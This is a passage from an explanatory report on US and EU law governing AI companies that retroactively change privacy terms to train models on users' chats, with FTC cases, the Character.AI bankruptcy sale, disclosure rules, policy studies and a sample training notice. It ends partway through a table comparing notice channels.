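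The Facebook case applied similar reasoning to privacy settings. In December 2009 Facebook made public some information that users had restricted, such as their lists of friends. The order that became final in 2012 required clear notice and "affirmative express consent" before Facebook shared users' non-public information with third parties beyond what their settings allowed. The FTC (2012) explained in a letter that this would prevent the kind of retroactive change it alleged Facebook had made. Breaking the order could cost up to $16,000 per violation per day, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over alleged violations. Because the consent requirement concerned sharing with third parties, it is a weaker precedent than Gateway for a company that trains its own model on its users' chats.

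In 2023 the FTC brought a case against the genetic-testing company 1Health, formerly Vitagene. The FTC alleged that the company had expanded the list of businesses it could share customers' data with, and had applied the change to people who had already sent in their DNA without telling them or asking for their consent. 1Health paid $75,000.

#### The 2024 warning about AI

The FTC connected these cases to AI training in a February blog post, *AI (and other) Companies* (2024). According to Security Boulevard's *FTC Warns AI Companies About Changing Policies to Leverage User Data* (2024), the agency wrote that it may be unfair or deceptive for a company to start using people's data for AI training and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to its terms or privacy policy. The agency cited Gateway as an earlier example.

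VentureBeat's *The FTC warned about quiet TOS changes for AI training* objected that the warning came late, since companies such as Google had already changed their policies in 2023. The warning was also a blog post rather than a binding rule, and its use of the word "may" leaves it unclear when such a change would be illegal.

Commentators drew a weaker lesson from the post than the Gateway order supports. Privacy Security Academy's *FTC Says If You Want to Use Data In a New Way* (2024) advised companies to give users actual notice before using their data in a new way. That is sensible for future chats, but for chats already stored, the order required each user's opt-in, which even a clear e-mail notice does not provide.

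#### What the present FTC enforces

The FTC still acts against broken privacy promises. On 30 March 2026 it announced a settlement with the dating app OkCupid and its affiliate Match Group Americas. OkCupid had told users that it shared personal information only with certain parties, such as service providers, business partners and related companies. According to Venable's *FTC OkCupid Settlement* (2026), the FTC alleged that OkCupid nevertheless gave Clarifai, an AI company, access to millions of users' photos, locations and demographic details. Clarifai had no business relationship with OkCupid, but OkCupid's founders had invested in it.

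OkCupid's settlement with the FTC bars it from misrepresenting how it collects, uses, shares or deletes personal data, or how its privacy controls work (Tonsager, *FTC Alleges OkCupid Data Sharing Amounted to a Deceptive Practice*). Christopher Mufarrige, the FTC's consumer-protection director, said, "The FTC enforces the privacy promises that companies make" (Bloomberg Government, *Match Group, OkCupid Reach FTC Agreement on Data Protection*, 2026).

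This was a deception case about data that a company handed over while its promise was still in force. It doesn't show whether the present FTC would use the unfairness test against a company that changed its policy and then trained on old chats. The agency has since turned to a different AI issue, arguing in a proposed policy statement, open for comment until 31 July 2026, that federal law overrides some state laws that make developers alter their models' output. The Gateway approach remains the safest guide to what the FTC could demand, but these actions don't show how aggressively it would enforce those demands.

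### Deleting the model as well as the data

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of Section 5, but it can seek an order that takes away what the company gained. For an AI developer, that may include the model.

In 2021 the FTC obtained an order against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. The FTC alleged that Everalbum had told users it would apply face recognition only if they switched it on. For most users, it was on by default until April 2019, and they couldn't switch it off. The company had also promised to delete the photos of people who deactivated their accounts, but kept them. It used some users' photos to develop face-recognition technology, which it sold to businesses. The settlement required Everalbum to delete the photos and videos of deactivated users, the face data it had extracted without consent, and the models and algorithms it had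 developed with users' images.

The FTC's 2023 case against Ring, Amazon's home-camera company, was closer to a dispute about a training notice. Ring had let staff and contractors view customers' private videos and had used videos to train algorithms. Ring cited its right to use recordings for product improvement and development, but the FTC alleged that this wording was buried in long documents and did not amount to consent. Ring agreed to pay $5.8 million and to delete the models and other products derived from videos it had reviewed unlawfully.

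A case over Amazon's voice assistant, Alexa, ended in a milder remedy the same year. Amazon had told users that they could delete their voice recordings and location data. According to the government's complaint, Amazon kept some of this data after users asked it to delete it, including written transcripts of children's recordings, and used retained data to improve Alexa. Amazon agreed to pay $25 million, a penalty available because the case also involved the federal law on children's data. It had to delete certain recordings and could not use data covered by deletion requests to create or improve its products, but it did not have to destroy its existing speech models.

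According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and told a member of Congress nine days later that it had also deleted any models trained on them. Clarifai had received the photos in 2014, so it had them for almost twelve years. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and the agency's settlement with OkCupid included no financial penalty.

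Deletion suits a face-recognition model built largely from one app's photos. A large language model may be trained on some chats among trillions of words from other sources, and destroying it would cost the company far more than the chats were worth. A regulator might prefer an order like Amazon's, which stops further use, or require the company to retrain from an earlier version. The threat of deletion still gives a company a strong reason to record which chats went into which model, because without those records it can't show that a smaller remedy would be enough.

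### When users are bound by changed terms

Users can't sue under the FTC Act themselves. If they sue for breach of contract, the company may reply that they agreed to the new terms, and a court has to decide whether they did.

Contract law varies by state, but one side generally can't change an agreement alone. For online terms, courts ask whether the user knew about them or had at least reasonably conspicuous notice, and whether the user then took an action that clearly showed agreement. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, set out this test in *Berman v. Freedom Financial* in 2022. Clicking "I agree" beside a visible link to the terms normally meets this test, but a link at the foot of a web page normally doesn't, because visitors can use the page without noticing it.

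In *Douglas v. Talk America* (2007), the same court held that customers have no duty to keep checking a company's website for changes to their contract. A telephone company had posted new terms on its website, and a customer who went on using the service said he didn't learn of them for four years. In *Jackson v. Amazon* (2023), Amazon said it had e-mailed its delivery drivers about new terms. It couldn't produce the e-mail or show that the driver in the case had received adequate notice, so the earlier terms still applied.

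Under American contract law, continued use can count as agreement if the company has clearly told users about the change and explained that continuing to use the service means accepting it. The GDPR's rule on consent is stricter. Even under American law, it is risky for a company to argue that users agreed to training because they received an e-mail with the subject line "We're updating our terms" that mentioned training only behind a link.

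The FTC can treat a change as unfair even if users clicked a button that made it part of a binding contract, particularly when they had no way to keep their old chats out of training. A privacy policy may not be a contract, and a user who sues over a broken promise in one may struggle to prove a financial loss.

### Suits over recorded calls

Plaintiffs can also sue under wiretap laws. California's Invasion of Privacy Act forbids outsiders to listen in on a call without the consent of everyone on it, and allows damages of $5,000 per violation. A company that listens to its own conversation with a customer isn't eavesdropping, so these suits depend on whether an AI supplier that records or transcribes the call counts as the company's tool or as a separate listener.

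In *Ambriz v. Google*, people who had phoned the customer-service lines of companies such as Verizon and Hulu sued Google over call-centre software that transcribed their calls and suggested replies to the human agents. Google argued that it was acting only as a tool for its business customers, and that its contracts stopped it from training on their data without permission. On 10 February 2025 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the case. The judge held that the plaintiffs had to allege only that Google was capable of using the calls for its own purposes, such as improving its AI models, not that it had done so.

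Under that reading, a supplier's terms matter greatly. A clause allowing training with the customer's permission reassures the customer, but a plaintiff can cite it as evidence that the supplier is able to train on the data. Other judges in the same district have required actual use of the data, reasoning that a supplier that only stores a call for its client is like a tape recorder. The *Ambriz* ruling allowed the claim to proceed without deciding whether Google had broken the law.

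*Brewer v. Otter.ai*, filed in August 2025, concerns training that the company openly describes. Otter's note-taking assistant joins video meetings and transcribes them. The plaintiff had no Otter account but had spoken in a meeting that another participant's assistant recorded. He alleged that Otter trains its speech recognition on such recordings and leaves it to account holders to get everyone else's permission. Otter's privacy policy disclosed that it trained on de-identified recordings, but that is a weak defense against someone who had never used the service or agreed to the policy. These are allegations from a complaint, not findings by a court.

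These laws are harder to apply to an ordinary typed chat, because the chatbot's maker is the other party to the conversation. The risk is greater for suppliers whose AI processes conversations between two other people.

### An example: a promise from 2023 and a new policy in 2026

Suppose a chatbot company wrote in its 2023 privacy policy: "We do not train our models on your conversations. We will e-mail you before any material change." On 1 June 2026 it posts a new policy under which it trains on chats unless the user opts out.

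Training is a new use that many users would care about, so the change is material. The company must first e-mail users about it, as promised. Posting the new policy on its website without sending the e-mail would break that promise, and Gateway faced a separate deception charge for breaking a promise of this kind.

Under the Gateway approach, the company may train on the 2023 chats only with the opt-in consent of the users who wrote them. The same rule applies to chats from 2024, 2025 and the first five months of 2026, because users wrote those under the old promise too. The company could show a pop-up that asks "May we also train on your conversations from before 1 June 2026?" and leave the old chats out of training if the user closes it. An opt-out link is not enough, and a switch preset to "on" is hard to describe as express consent. Most people who have stopped using the service will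 never answer, so their chats stay out. The National Law Review similarly warns that using existing customer data in ways not covered by the policy in force when it was collected could be problematic.

In the United States, the company may use an opt-out default for chats typed after 1 June if it announces the change clearly and the opt-out works as described. It would be safer to start only after each user has received the e-mail or seen a pop-up, even though the Gateway order set the cutoff at the date of posting. Otherwise, someone who was on holiday on 1 June and had no warning would be in much the same position as Gateway's customers.

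A conversation that began in 2023 and continues in July 2026 is harder to handle. When the user adds a question, the model may receive the earlier messages as context, and the company may want to store the whole exchange as one training example. Anthropic's 2025 changes covered old chats that users resumed as well as new ones. A company that wants to do this should say so in the pop-up and ask for agreement. Otherwise, it should train only on messages from 1 June onward and leave out any reply that repeats the older text.

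If the company has already trained on the old chats, asking users for consent now won't undo the breach. It should stop using the chats and identify which models were trained on them, since the FTC could seek the deletion of those models. For users in the EU, the tests for legitimate interest and compatible purposes still apply.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

The duty to keep a promise may also pass to another company. Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional characters. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, and proposed in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets. According to *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data* (Jones, 2026), the assets included its models, training datasets and users' private conversations.

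Congress added a rule for such cases to bankruptcy law in 2005, after the failed retailer Toysmart tried to sell customer data it had promised never to share. If a company's privacy policy on the day it files for bankruptcy forbids transferring personal data to outsiders, then before any sale that would breach the policy, the court must appoint a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on the sale. The court must also consider whether the sale would break other laws.

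The policy that counts is therefore the one in force when the company files for bankruptcy, whereas under the Gateway approach it is the one in force when the company collected the data. The difference matters because Character.AI updated its policy on 1 July 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026), the July version allowed the company to "disclose certain information" in connection with a sale of its assets. The US Trustee, the Justice Department office that oversees bankruptcies, called this ambiguous because "disclose" need not mean "sell". Character.AI replied that its policy permitted the sale and that the law therefore didn't require an ombudsman, though it was willing to accept one in appropriate circumstances.

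The Trustee also noted that the company had updated the policy while apparently trying to sell its assets. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the Trustee wanted Character.AI to put the earlier versions on record and show how it had told users about the changes. The July update matters little if the earlier versions already provided for a sale. Otherwise, people who chatted before July have a complaint much like that of Gateway's customers.

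Forty-two attorneys general objected to the sale in November, citing another line in the policy, "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration" (Constantin, 2026, *Character.AI 'promised users they would never sell' data, AGs say*). The sale covered more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Users had discussed self-harm and eating disorders with characters presented as therapists. Some of those characters told them that nothing would leave the conversation, although a character's reply is not the company's written policy.

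The bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, was one day old when Character.AI chose it as lead bidder. It signed a contract on 16 November to pay $10 million. According to Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, the contract made the deal depend on a court order moving the chats "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's assurances about user consent would lapse when the sale closed, and the buyer made no privacy commitment for the period afterwards. The states argued that the buyer would not even have to honour requests to delete data, according to Duncan (2026), in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats*. On those terms, the contract would not stop the buyer from training new models on the chats.

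Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US digital-rights group, told Smalley that a buyer would remain bound by the old privacy policy unless users agreed to a change. That fits the FTC's approach to earlier promises, but the buyer wanted a court order that imposed no duties it hadn't accepted. Saubestre also thought users should at least have to opt in before a company sells their data. Smalley reported that in another bankruptcy, Google had offered the defunct Spirit Airlines $10 million for employees' personal data, also for the stated purpose of training.

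Character.AI announced on 2 December in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million. The company denied that this was a sale to a data buyer. It said the new owner would keep the service running and that the chats would move so users could still open them. It also said that no accounts or data of users under 18 would be transferred, which addresses one of the states' main objections, at least for minors who gave their real age.

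Character.AI also described the buyer as committed to its existing privacy standards. That commitment is weaker than a contractual duty, and it leaves open whether the buyer will train on adult users' old chats. Jones wants the court to pause the sale of both the data and the models until it knows whether Character.AI had the right to use the data used to build them.

North Carolina's attorney general said on 30 November that the court had ordered that an ombudsman be appointed, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026). The judge has yet to approve the sale. The hearing is set for 7 and 8 December 2026, and Character.AI expects to complete the transfer around the end of the month.

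## Writing the notice: what it must say and what notices do say

Character.AI and the US Trustee disagreed about whether "disclose" in a privacy policy can mean "sell". More exact wording prevents many such disputes, and several laws now specify part of what a company must write about training. These laws apply to different documents, so a chatbot maker with users in Europe, California and Connecticut has to describe its use of chats in its privacy policy, in a statement about its training data, and in a summary for each model.

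### What the GDPR requires

Article 12 of the GDPR is about style. Information must be concise, easy to find and in clear and plain language, especially if it is meant for children. Article 13 lists what a company must tell people when it collects data from them directly, as a chatbot maker does. Besides the company's name and contact details, the items that matter most for training are:

- the purpose of the training and the legal ground for it;
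- the interest the company is pursuing, if the ground is legitimate interest;
- who receives the data, such as outside contractors who review chats, and whether it leaves Europe;
- the retention period or, if the company can't give one, the criteria for setting it;
- the user's rights, including the rights to see, correct and delete data, to withdraw consent and to complain to a regulator.

Article 21 of the GDPR requires more prominent notice of the right to object than of users' other rights. The company must point it out clearly and separately from other information, no later than its first communication with the user. A sentence in the middle of a long policy doesn't meet that standard.

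When a company announces training as a new purpose for chats it already holds, it must also repeat the relevant details, such as the retention period and the user's rights.

Article 14 covers people whose data the company got from someone else, such as the landlord named in the tenant's lease. The company must also tell them what kinds of data it holds and where it got them, normally within a month. It doesn't have to contact them if that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, but it must then protect their interests in other ways, such as by publishing the information. A chatbot maker rarely has a way to reach the landlord, so its public policy needs a passage for people who have never used the chatbot.

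The EU's data-protection regulators explained these duties in guidelines on transparency, last revised in 2018. One of their examples of poor wording is "We may use your personal data to develop new services", because readers can't tell what the services are or how their data would help. The regulators also advise against words such as "may", "might" and "often", and say a company that uses them should be able to show why it couldn't be more definite. The guidelines aren't binding, but a company that ignores them will have to defend its wording to the regulators who wrote them.

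### What California and Connecticut require

California's main privacy law, the California Consumer Privacy Act, requires a company to post a privacy policy and link to it from its home page or app. According to *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the policy must list the categories of personal information the company collected in the past 12 months, the source of each category, the business purpose, and any third parties that received the information. The policy is supposed to be comprehensive, but these items don't include a separate statement about AI training, so a company may try to fit training under a broad purpose such as product development.

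A newer California law, AB 2013, deals with training directly. Since 1 January 2026, *Civil Code section 3111* has required developers to post documentation about the data used to train generative AI systems offered to Californians and released or substantially modified since the start of 2022. The documentation must include a high-level summary of the datasets and, according to Tech Policy Press, details such as who owns them, how the developer acquired them, and whether they include personal information.

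In its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, OpenAI lists information that users "provide or generate" as one of its sources. The law firm Goodwin (2026) compared this statement with Anthropic's and found that both described general categories, including data from users, without identifying a specific dataset. Goodwin expects other developers to model their statements on these two. King and colleagues had predicted that the law would do little for transparency because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce. The first statements support their point about summaries, since a ChatGPT user can learn from OpenAI's that users' information is a source, but not how much of it the company uses.

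Connecticut has the most direct rule. Since 1 July 2026, the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 25-113* (2025) has required a privacy notice to state whether the company "collects, uses or sells personal data for the purpose of training large language models". The word "whether" means that a covered retailer that does none of these things must say so too. The act also extends the state's privacy law to many businesses it didn't cover before, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *Connecticut Dramatically Expands Its Data Privacy Act*.

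A company can comply with the training rule in one sentence. It doesn't have to say which data it uses, whether training is on by default or how to stop it. A company that trains only an image generator could truthfully answer no. Still, a reader can search a policy for this sentence and get an answer, which isn't possible with many older policies.

The Act also requires the notice to state the month and year of its last update and to be available in every language in which the company offers its product. The company needs consent for a material new purpose that is neither reasonably necessary for the purposes it disclosed nor compatible with them. The factors for judging this closely resemble those in the GDPR's compatibility test, and include what the consumer could reasonably expect when the company collected the data.

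When a company makes a material change that applies to data it has already collected, it must notify the people affected and give them a reasonable opportunity to withdraw consent to any materially different use of that data. On its own, this would be an opt-out, which is weaker than the opt-in that the FTC's Gateway order requires for old data. A company that wants to train on old chats should therefore first check whether the rule on new purposes requires consent.

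Connecticut's attorney general has also applied the training rule to bought data. AI developers that buy datasets containing state residents' personal information must ensure that those residents received proper notice, according to a summary of the attorney general's advisory published by Mondaq, a legal-news site.

### The EU's summary for each model

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of what they trained each model on, using a standard form. The form is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Its entry on user data has two yes-or-no questions:

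- Did the developer train the model on users' interactions with its AI, such as their prompts?
- Did it train the model on data from its other services or products?

A developer that answers yes to the question about other services must describe those services in general terms and tick whether the user data was text, images, video, audio or something else. The form doesn't require the developer to say how many users' data it used, whether those users had a choice or how it filtered the data. The Commission calls the required details "minimal information" and says the summary doesn't replace the notices required by data-protection law. Even so, a yes-or-no answer leaves less room for vagueness than a sentence with "may" in it, and a regulator can compare the answer with the developer's privacy policy.

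The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for older ones. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, scored the summaries they could find in January 2026 against 242 criteria, 14 of them on user data. They found four, and a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 that may not have been intended as a summary. None came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI.

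All four summaries scored 100% for transparency about user data. Phi-4 scored zero because Microsoft had left the section out. In answer to another question, Microsoft wrote that it "follows all relevant laws and regulations pertaining to personal information", which Blankvoort and colleagues found neither relevant nor clear. The perfect scores are weaker evidence of transparency than they seem, because the scoring counts only the questions that apply, and a developer that trains on no user data can get full marks by answering no twice. That is probably what happened here. The harder test is how companies with large consumer chatbots fill in the form.

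More summaries had appeared by August, when enforcement began. That month the AI Accountability Lab, the Dublin research group where Blankvoort and Pandit work, published an update titled *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*. It criticises Google for covering a broad family of models in one summary even though it trained them differently. Anthropic and Mistral published separate summaries for models in the same family, and these often show important differences. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model and all later releases in its lifecycle, so readers depend on OpenAI to update the summary if it trains those releases on different data.

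### What six developers disclosed

King and colleagues at Stanford University examined 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together had nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. They started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to pages about the chatbot. They also opened a new account with each chatbot and collected the documents they came across during sign-up, in the chat window and in the settings.

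The researchers labelled passages by hand, and a second person checked each set. They took most of their categories from California's privacy act and some from the GDPR, and added new ones for AI training. They left out technical documents such as model cards because they assumed users should be able to find what they need through the policy or the chatbot itself. Their results account for Anthropic's switch to training by default, announced in August 2025.

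| Practice | Amazon | Anthropic | Google | Meta | Microsoft | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trains on chats by default | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers a clear opt-out | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes |
| Keeps chats indefinitely | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Personalises the chatbot | Not specified | Not specified | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
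| Allows accounts for ages 13 to 18 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

King and colleagues write in their abstract that all six companies appear to train on chats by default, yet their table lists Amazon as "Not specified". The table records what the companies disclosed in their privacy policies, and Amazon's policies mentioned neither AI training nor the collection of chats. For the claim about all six, the researchers also relied on a notice in the interface of Amazon's chatbot, Nova, where Amazon told users that it might review and keep their interactions to "provide, develop, and improve our services, including AI models".

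The policies therefore support the claim for five companies. For Amazon, the claim depends on reading "improve" as "train", which is reasonable, and "appear" is the right word for it. An Amazon customer who read only the privacy policy would have learned nothing about training on user data.

The researchers also recorded which kinds of data each company disclosed as training material:

| Training data | Companies that disclosed training on it | Companies that ruled it out |
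|---|---|---|
| Chats | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | None |
| Uploaded documents | Google, Meta | Microsoft |
| Uploaded images | Meta | Google |
| Chats annotated by people | Google, OpenAI | None |
| User feedback | Anthropic, Google | None |
| Public web data | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | None |
| Licensed data | Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI | None |
| Data from the company's other products | Google, Meta, Microsoft | OpenAI |

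The researchers marked companies missing from a row as "not specified", as they did for 22 of the 48 possible entries. This label can mean that the company didn't mention the practice or that its wording was too ambiguous to classify, so it isn't evidence that the company excludes the data.

Single entries also need care because the tables don't always agree with the paper's text. King and colleagues write in the text that OpenAI and Amazon may train on uploaded files, and that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI may train on uploaded images, but the table counts none of these as disclosed. Some of the companies have since changed their practices. The broad pattern of omissions is more reliable than any one entry.

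#### Facts scattered over side documents

To find out what OpenAI did with chats, the researchers had to read at least six documents: the main policy, an addendum on data processing and four pages of frequently asked questions. Google and Anthropic also explained important parts of their training in separate notices. In nearly every case, the researchers found a side document describing practices missing from the company's main policy.

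Side documents are often easier to read than the main policy, but most companies e-mail users only when the main policy changes substantially. A company can therefore make important changes to what a side document says about training without alerting anyone.

King and colleagues want companies to include everything in the main policy and use the other pages to highlight it. This would make long policies longer. They acknowledge that longer disclosures aren't a solution in themselves, and they also want standard formats that are easier to use.

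#### Children's data

Four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats, according to King and colleagues, but the evidence differs by company. Google disclosed that it trained on data from users aged 13 to 18 if they opted in. Microsoft allowed under-18s to use Copilot but excluded their data from training. Anthropic didn't accept users under 18, though it didn't verify age at sign-up.

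The finding is an inference for Amazon, Meta and OpenAI. None of them explained how it treated teenagers' chats, though one sentence in each policy would have settled the question for parents. The researchers reasoned that a company that accepts 13-year-olds and mentions no exception probably trains on their chats as it does on everyone else's. The inference is weakest for Amazon because, according to the text, it accepted users from the age of 13, but according to the table it did not.

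#### Retention and filtering

The paper is also inconsistent about retention. According to the table, three companies keep chats indefinitely, but according to the text, all six appear to keep some that long, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Both can be right if the table refers to ordinary chats and the text includes exceptions, but the researchers don't explain the difference.

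Meta wrote that it keeps information "as long as we need it to provide our Products", among other purposes. The GDPR lets a company state criteria instead of a retention period, but nobody can tell from this criterion when Meta will delete a chat. Google's 18-month default for Gemini chats gives users a date they can check.

Only Microsoft listed the kinds of personal information it removes from chats before training. Amazon, Google and Meta didn't say whether they de-identify the data. King and colleagues cite a Business Insider report in which contractors who reviewed Meta's chats said they routinely saw information that identified users.

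### How long, difficult and vague the policies are

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tracks changes in the privacy documents of 11 AI providers in five countries up to August 2025, using copies from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The collection includes 74 versions of main privacy policies from nine of the providers, including 22 versions from OpenAI. It excludes Google's and Meta's main policies because they cover many products unrelated to AI, and includes only those companies' AI-specific documents.

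They compared the policies with figures that other researchers had published for general software, such as websites and mobile apps:

| Measure | AI providers | General software |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length | 3,346 words | 2,178 words (2019) |
| Median length | 2,901 words | 1,522 words (2019) |
| Median reading grade | 14.77 in 2023; 15.74 in 2025 | 13.20 (2019) |
| Sentences with a vague word | 81% in 2023; 75% in 2025 | 72% (2021) |

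The reading grade is the number of years of American schooling a reader supposedly needs, so a score close to 16 corresponds to the end of a four-year university degree. The Flesch-Kincaid formula calculates it from the average length of sentences and words:

Grade = 0.39 × (words per sentence) + 11.8 × (syllables per word) − 15.59

The researchers measured vagueness by counting the sentences that contained at least one word from a list of obfuscating terms, such as "might" or "sometimes". The share of such sentences fell after 2023, but the policies grew longer, so the average number of vague words per policy still rose from about 200 to about 300.

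Neither measure shows whether a reader can understand what happens to a chat. "We may use content to improve our services" has eight words and about twelve syllables, which gives a reading grade of about 5, the level of a ten-year-old. Yet even a lawyer couldn't tell from it whether the company trains on chats. A word list can catch "may" but would probably miss "improve", an ordinary verb that does more to hide the meaning.

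#### Why the older figures are a weak comparison

The mean AI policy was 53.6% longer than the mean policy for general software, but the general software figure dates from March 2019, so some of the gap may well reflect growth in all kinds of privacy policies between 2019 and 2025. Policies had already been getting longer and harder to read for two decades before 2019. Nineteen more US states have passed privacy laws since California's took effect in 2020, and each law can add to a policy whether or not the company works on AI.

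The comparison also depends on the software's popularity. Tao and colleagues cite an average of 3,200 words for the policies of higher-ranked software in 2018, and the AI providers' policies were only about 5% longer than that. The difference in vagueness is similarly small, at three percentage points between general software in 2021 and AI providers in 2025.

The researchers call the older figures a historical baseline, not a control group. They avoided newer policies for general software because many of those now cover AI features. Their figures show that AI providers' policies are long and difficult, but don't establish whether AI is the cause. Testing that would require a comparison with policies from the same year for equally popular services without AI features.

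#### What set off the changes

Tao and colleagues found 3,463 sentence-level edits between successive policy versions and compared their timing with 18 events. Updates often coincided with new products. When Mistral launched a product in December 2023, for example, it replaced a statement that it "does not collect private or customer data" with disclosures about the data it collected.

Companies often changed their privacy policies some time after regulators acted. OpenAI added explanations of its legal grounds and model training one month after Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in March 2023. xAI, the developer of Grok, added a section for Europe nearly three months after the Irish regulator went to court over X's use of Europeans' posts in August 2024. A 2023 US executive order on AI had no visible effect, perhaps because it was aimed mostly at federal agencies. The researchers stress that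 this timing doesn't prove what caused an edit.

After the study ended, new features continued to change what notices had to cover. In November 2025, Google announced that its Gemini Deep Research tool could draw on users' Gmail, Drive and Chat accounts (Naidu, 2026, *Trends in AI data collection by Big Tech and regulatory responses*).

Some edits weakened earlier assurances. Mistral changed "best practices" for filtering out personal data to "good practices", and in May 2025 it deleted a statement that it made "commercially reasonable efforts" to de-identify data before training. OpenAI removed "may" from a sentence in its European policy about aggregating data and later put it back. A user who notices such an edit can't tell whether the company changed its practice or only reworded the policy on its lawyers' advice.

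The researchers also found that xAI's and Alibaba's clauses about thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings closely resemble an earlier Anthropic clause. Borrowing a clear clause saves work, but the company still has to check that the clause describes its own product.

### Rewriting a vague clause

The sentence "We may use content to improve our services" would fit almost any online company. Readers have to guess what it means, and some guesses have caused public alarm about clauses that had nothing to do with training.

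Suppose the chatbot company from the previous section, which began training on new chats on 1 June 2026, wants to replace this sentence. It relies on legitimate interest in the EU and offers an opt-out everywhere. It could write:

> We train our large language models on the messages and files in your chats, the replies you receive and the ratings you give. We do this so that our chatbot answers more accurately in the languages our users write. We train only on chats from 1 June 2026 onward. Training is on unless you turn it off in Settings, under "Model training". If you turn it off, we leave all your chats out of every training run that starts after that day. We cannot remove what a finished model has already learned. Before training, our software removes names, phone numbers and addresses, but it misses some. Our staff and contractors read about one chat in a thousand. We keep chats for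 training for 18 months and then delete them. We do not sell them. If you live in the EU, you have the right to object to this training at any time, and turning it off counts as an objection. People who do not use our chatbot can object through the form on our privacy page. Our legal ground is our legitimate interest in offering a chatbot that gives accurate answers in European languages. You can also ask to see, correct or delete your data, and you can complain to your national data-protection regulator. We last updated this notice in June 2026.

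The changes have these reasons:

- "We train" replaces "We may use". The company has decided to train, so "may" would suggest a doubt that doesn't exist.
- "Messages and files in your chats", replies and ratings replace "content", which could have meant anything from a profile photo to a private document. This also helps to meet California's requirement to list categories of data and their sources.
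- "Our large language models" and the aim of more accurate answers replace "improve our services". The GDPR requires a purpose that people can understand, and Connecticut requires a statement about language-model training in particular. "We do not sell them" answers the part of Connecticut's question about sales.
- The date of 1 June tells existing users that the company is keeping its earlier promise about their old chats.
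- The default and the name of the setting tell users what happens if they do nothing and where to change it. The next two sentences explain what the setting can and can't do.
- The sentence about staff and contractors covers people who receive the data. Admitting that the filter misses some details stops users from relying on it too much.
- "18 months" gives a retention period that a user or regulator can check.
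- The right to object opens its own paragraph, because the GDPR requires companies to present it separately. The company should also put it in the pop-up or e-mail that announces the training.
- The form for people who don't use the chatbot gives someone like the landlord a way to object.
- The legal ground comes with the interest behind it, as Article 13 requires. "Legitimate interest" on its own would tell most readers nothing.
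- The month and year meet Connecticut's rule and help readers compare versions.

The new text has about 220 words, while the old sentence had eight, so the policy is worse if judged by length alone. The company could make up for some of this by cutting repetition elsewhere and putting the first two paragraphs in the pop-up, with a link to the rest.

Each exact statement is one more promise the FTC can enforce. If the company keeps a chat for 19 months, longer than its new notice says, it has broken its word, which could hardly happen under the old sentence. But the old sentence is no safer in Europe, because such a vague purpose makes it hard to show that the training is necessary. A company that uses one text everywhere should check every number with its engineers before publishing it, and update the text before changing its practice.

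Better wording can't supply a missing legal ground or satisfy the GDPR's rules on special category data. The clause also doesn't replace the California documentation or the EU summary. The company must answer yes to the EU form's question about users' interactions with its AI, and its California statement must be consistent with that answer.

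## Telling users, and finding out whether they noticed and understood

A clear clause helps only the people who read it, and few chatbot users read privacy policies. Malki, Polamarasetty and colleagues (2025), in *Hoovered up as a data point*, asked 211 British users what they had done to protect their privacy, and 24% said they had read a chatbot's policy or terms. The true share may be lower, since people tend to overreport reading such documents. Gumusel, Yan and Otenen (2026), in *From Awareness to Practice*, also found that their 267 US participants seldom read the policies, but the researchers recruited partly among friends and colleagues, so the sample doesn't represent US users as a whole. A company that wants to train on user data therefore has to tell its users directly.

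### Four ways of announcing a change

A company can edit its policy without telling anyone, send an email, add a notice to its app's notification list, or show a pop-up that blocks the service until the user responds.

| Channel | Who is likely to see it | Who misses it | Time to react |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent policy edit | Journalists, regulators and services that track policies | Nearly all users | None, unless the policy names a later start date |
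| E-mail | Users with a working address, including some who no longer log in | People who delete it unread or stop after the first lines | From reading it until training starts |
| Notification list | Users who log in and open the list | People who ignore the list or rarely log in | From opening the list until training starts |
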